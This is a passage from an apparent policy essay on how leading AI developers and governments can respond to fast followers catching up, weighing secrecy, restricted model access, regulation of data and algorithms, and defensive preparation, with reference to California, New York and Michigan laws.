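The leader would also gain more from a slowdown if others joined it. If everyone's compute stopped growing while methods still improved threefold a year, the same 2.5-fold advantage would give it a ten-month lead instead of a four-month one. A leader acting alone has to measure its lead over its nearest competitor, which may be another rich company with just as many chips, and that lead may be too short to give up three months.

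### Replies to fast followers, and their costs

Developers can protect a lead by publishing less. At the growth rate used here, keeping a twofold improvement secret preserves about three months of lead over a follower that would otherwise have copied it. This hurts academics, small companies and anyone who wants to check a developer's claims. Keeping safety methods secret would be self-defeating, since a follower that is about to have the same dangerous capability should have the same safeguards. Some methods improve both safety and capability, so developers can't always share one without the other. It is easier to share information about risk without revealing how a model was built. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their risk assessments but lets them remove trade secrets.

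They can also restrict access to their strongest models. Followers then can't train on those models' outputs, though in the earlier example this lengthened the lag only from four months to ten at most. The developer loses revenue, and defenders it hasn't approved can't use the models. Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. A rule like that also shuts out defenders in allied countries. Restricted models still need oversight, because a company can use them internally while outsiders know little about them. California requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from such internal use.

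Gundlach and colleagues propose that regulators look beyond compute to data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. This addresses the real causes of catching up, but ideas are harder to control than chips, which officials can count, because they can spread in conversation or occur to two people independently. Controlling ideas would also mean controlling ordinary research. New York's legislators faced a smaller version of this problem. An earlier draft of their law covered distilled models whose compute cost at least $5 million, apparently because of DeepSeek. They dropped the clause, which CSIS points out would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. A Michigan bill instead uses spending thresholds, covering developers that spent over $5 million of compute on a model and over $100 million on all their models in a year. It would cover a company whose cheap final training run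 depended on expensive experiments, but not one that copied another developer's work.

The remaining option is to accept that capabilities will spread and prepare for it. Governments can arrange for leading developers to share early warnings, pay for repairs to vulnerable software and build up defences against biological attack before the capability is cheap. Unlike the other measures, this still helps if a follower catches up sooner than expected. It is expensive, though, and much of the money will go on threats that never appear. Where attack is much easier than defence, preparation may not be enough however much governments spend, and they would have to rely on delaying the spread instead.
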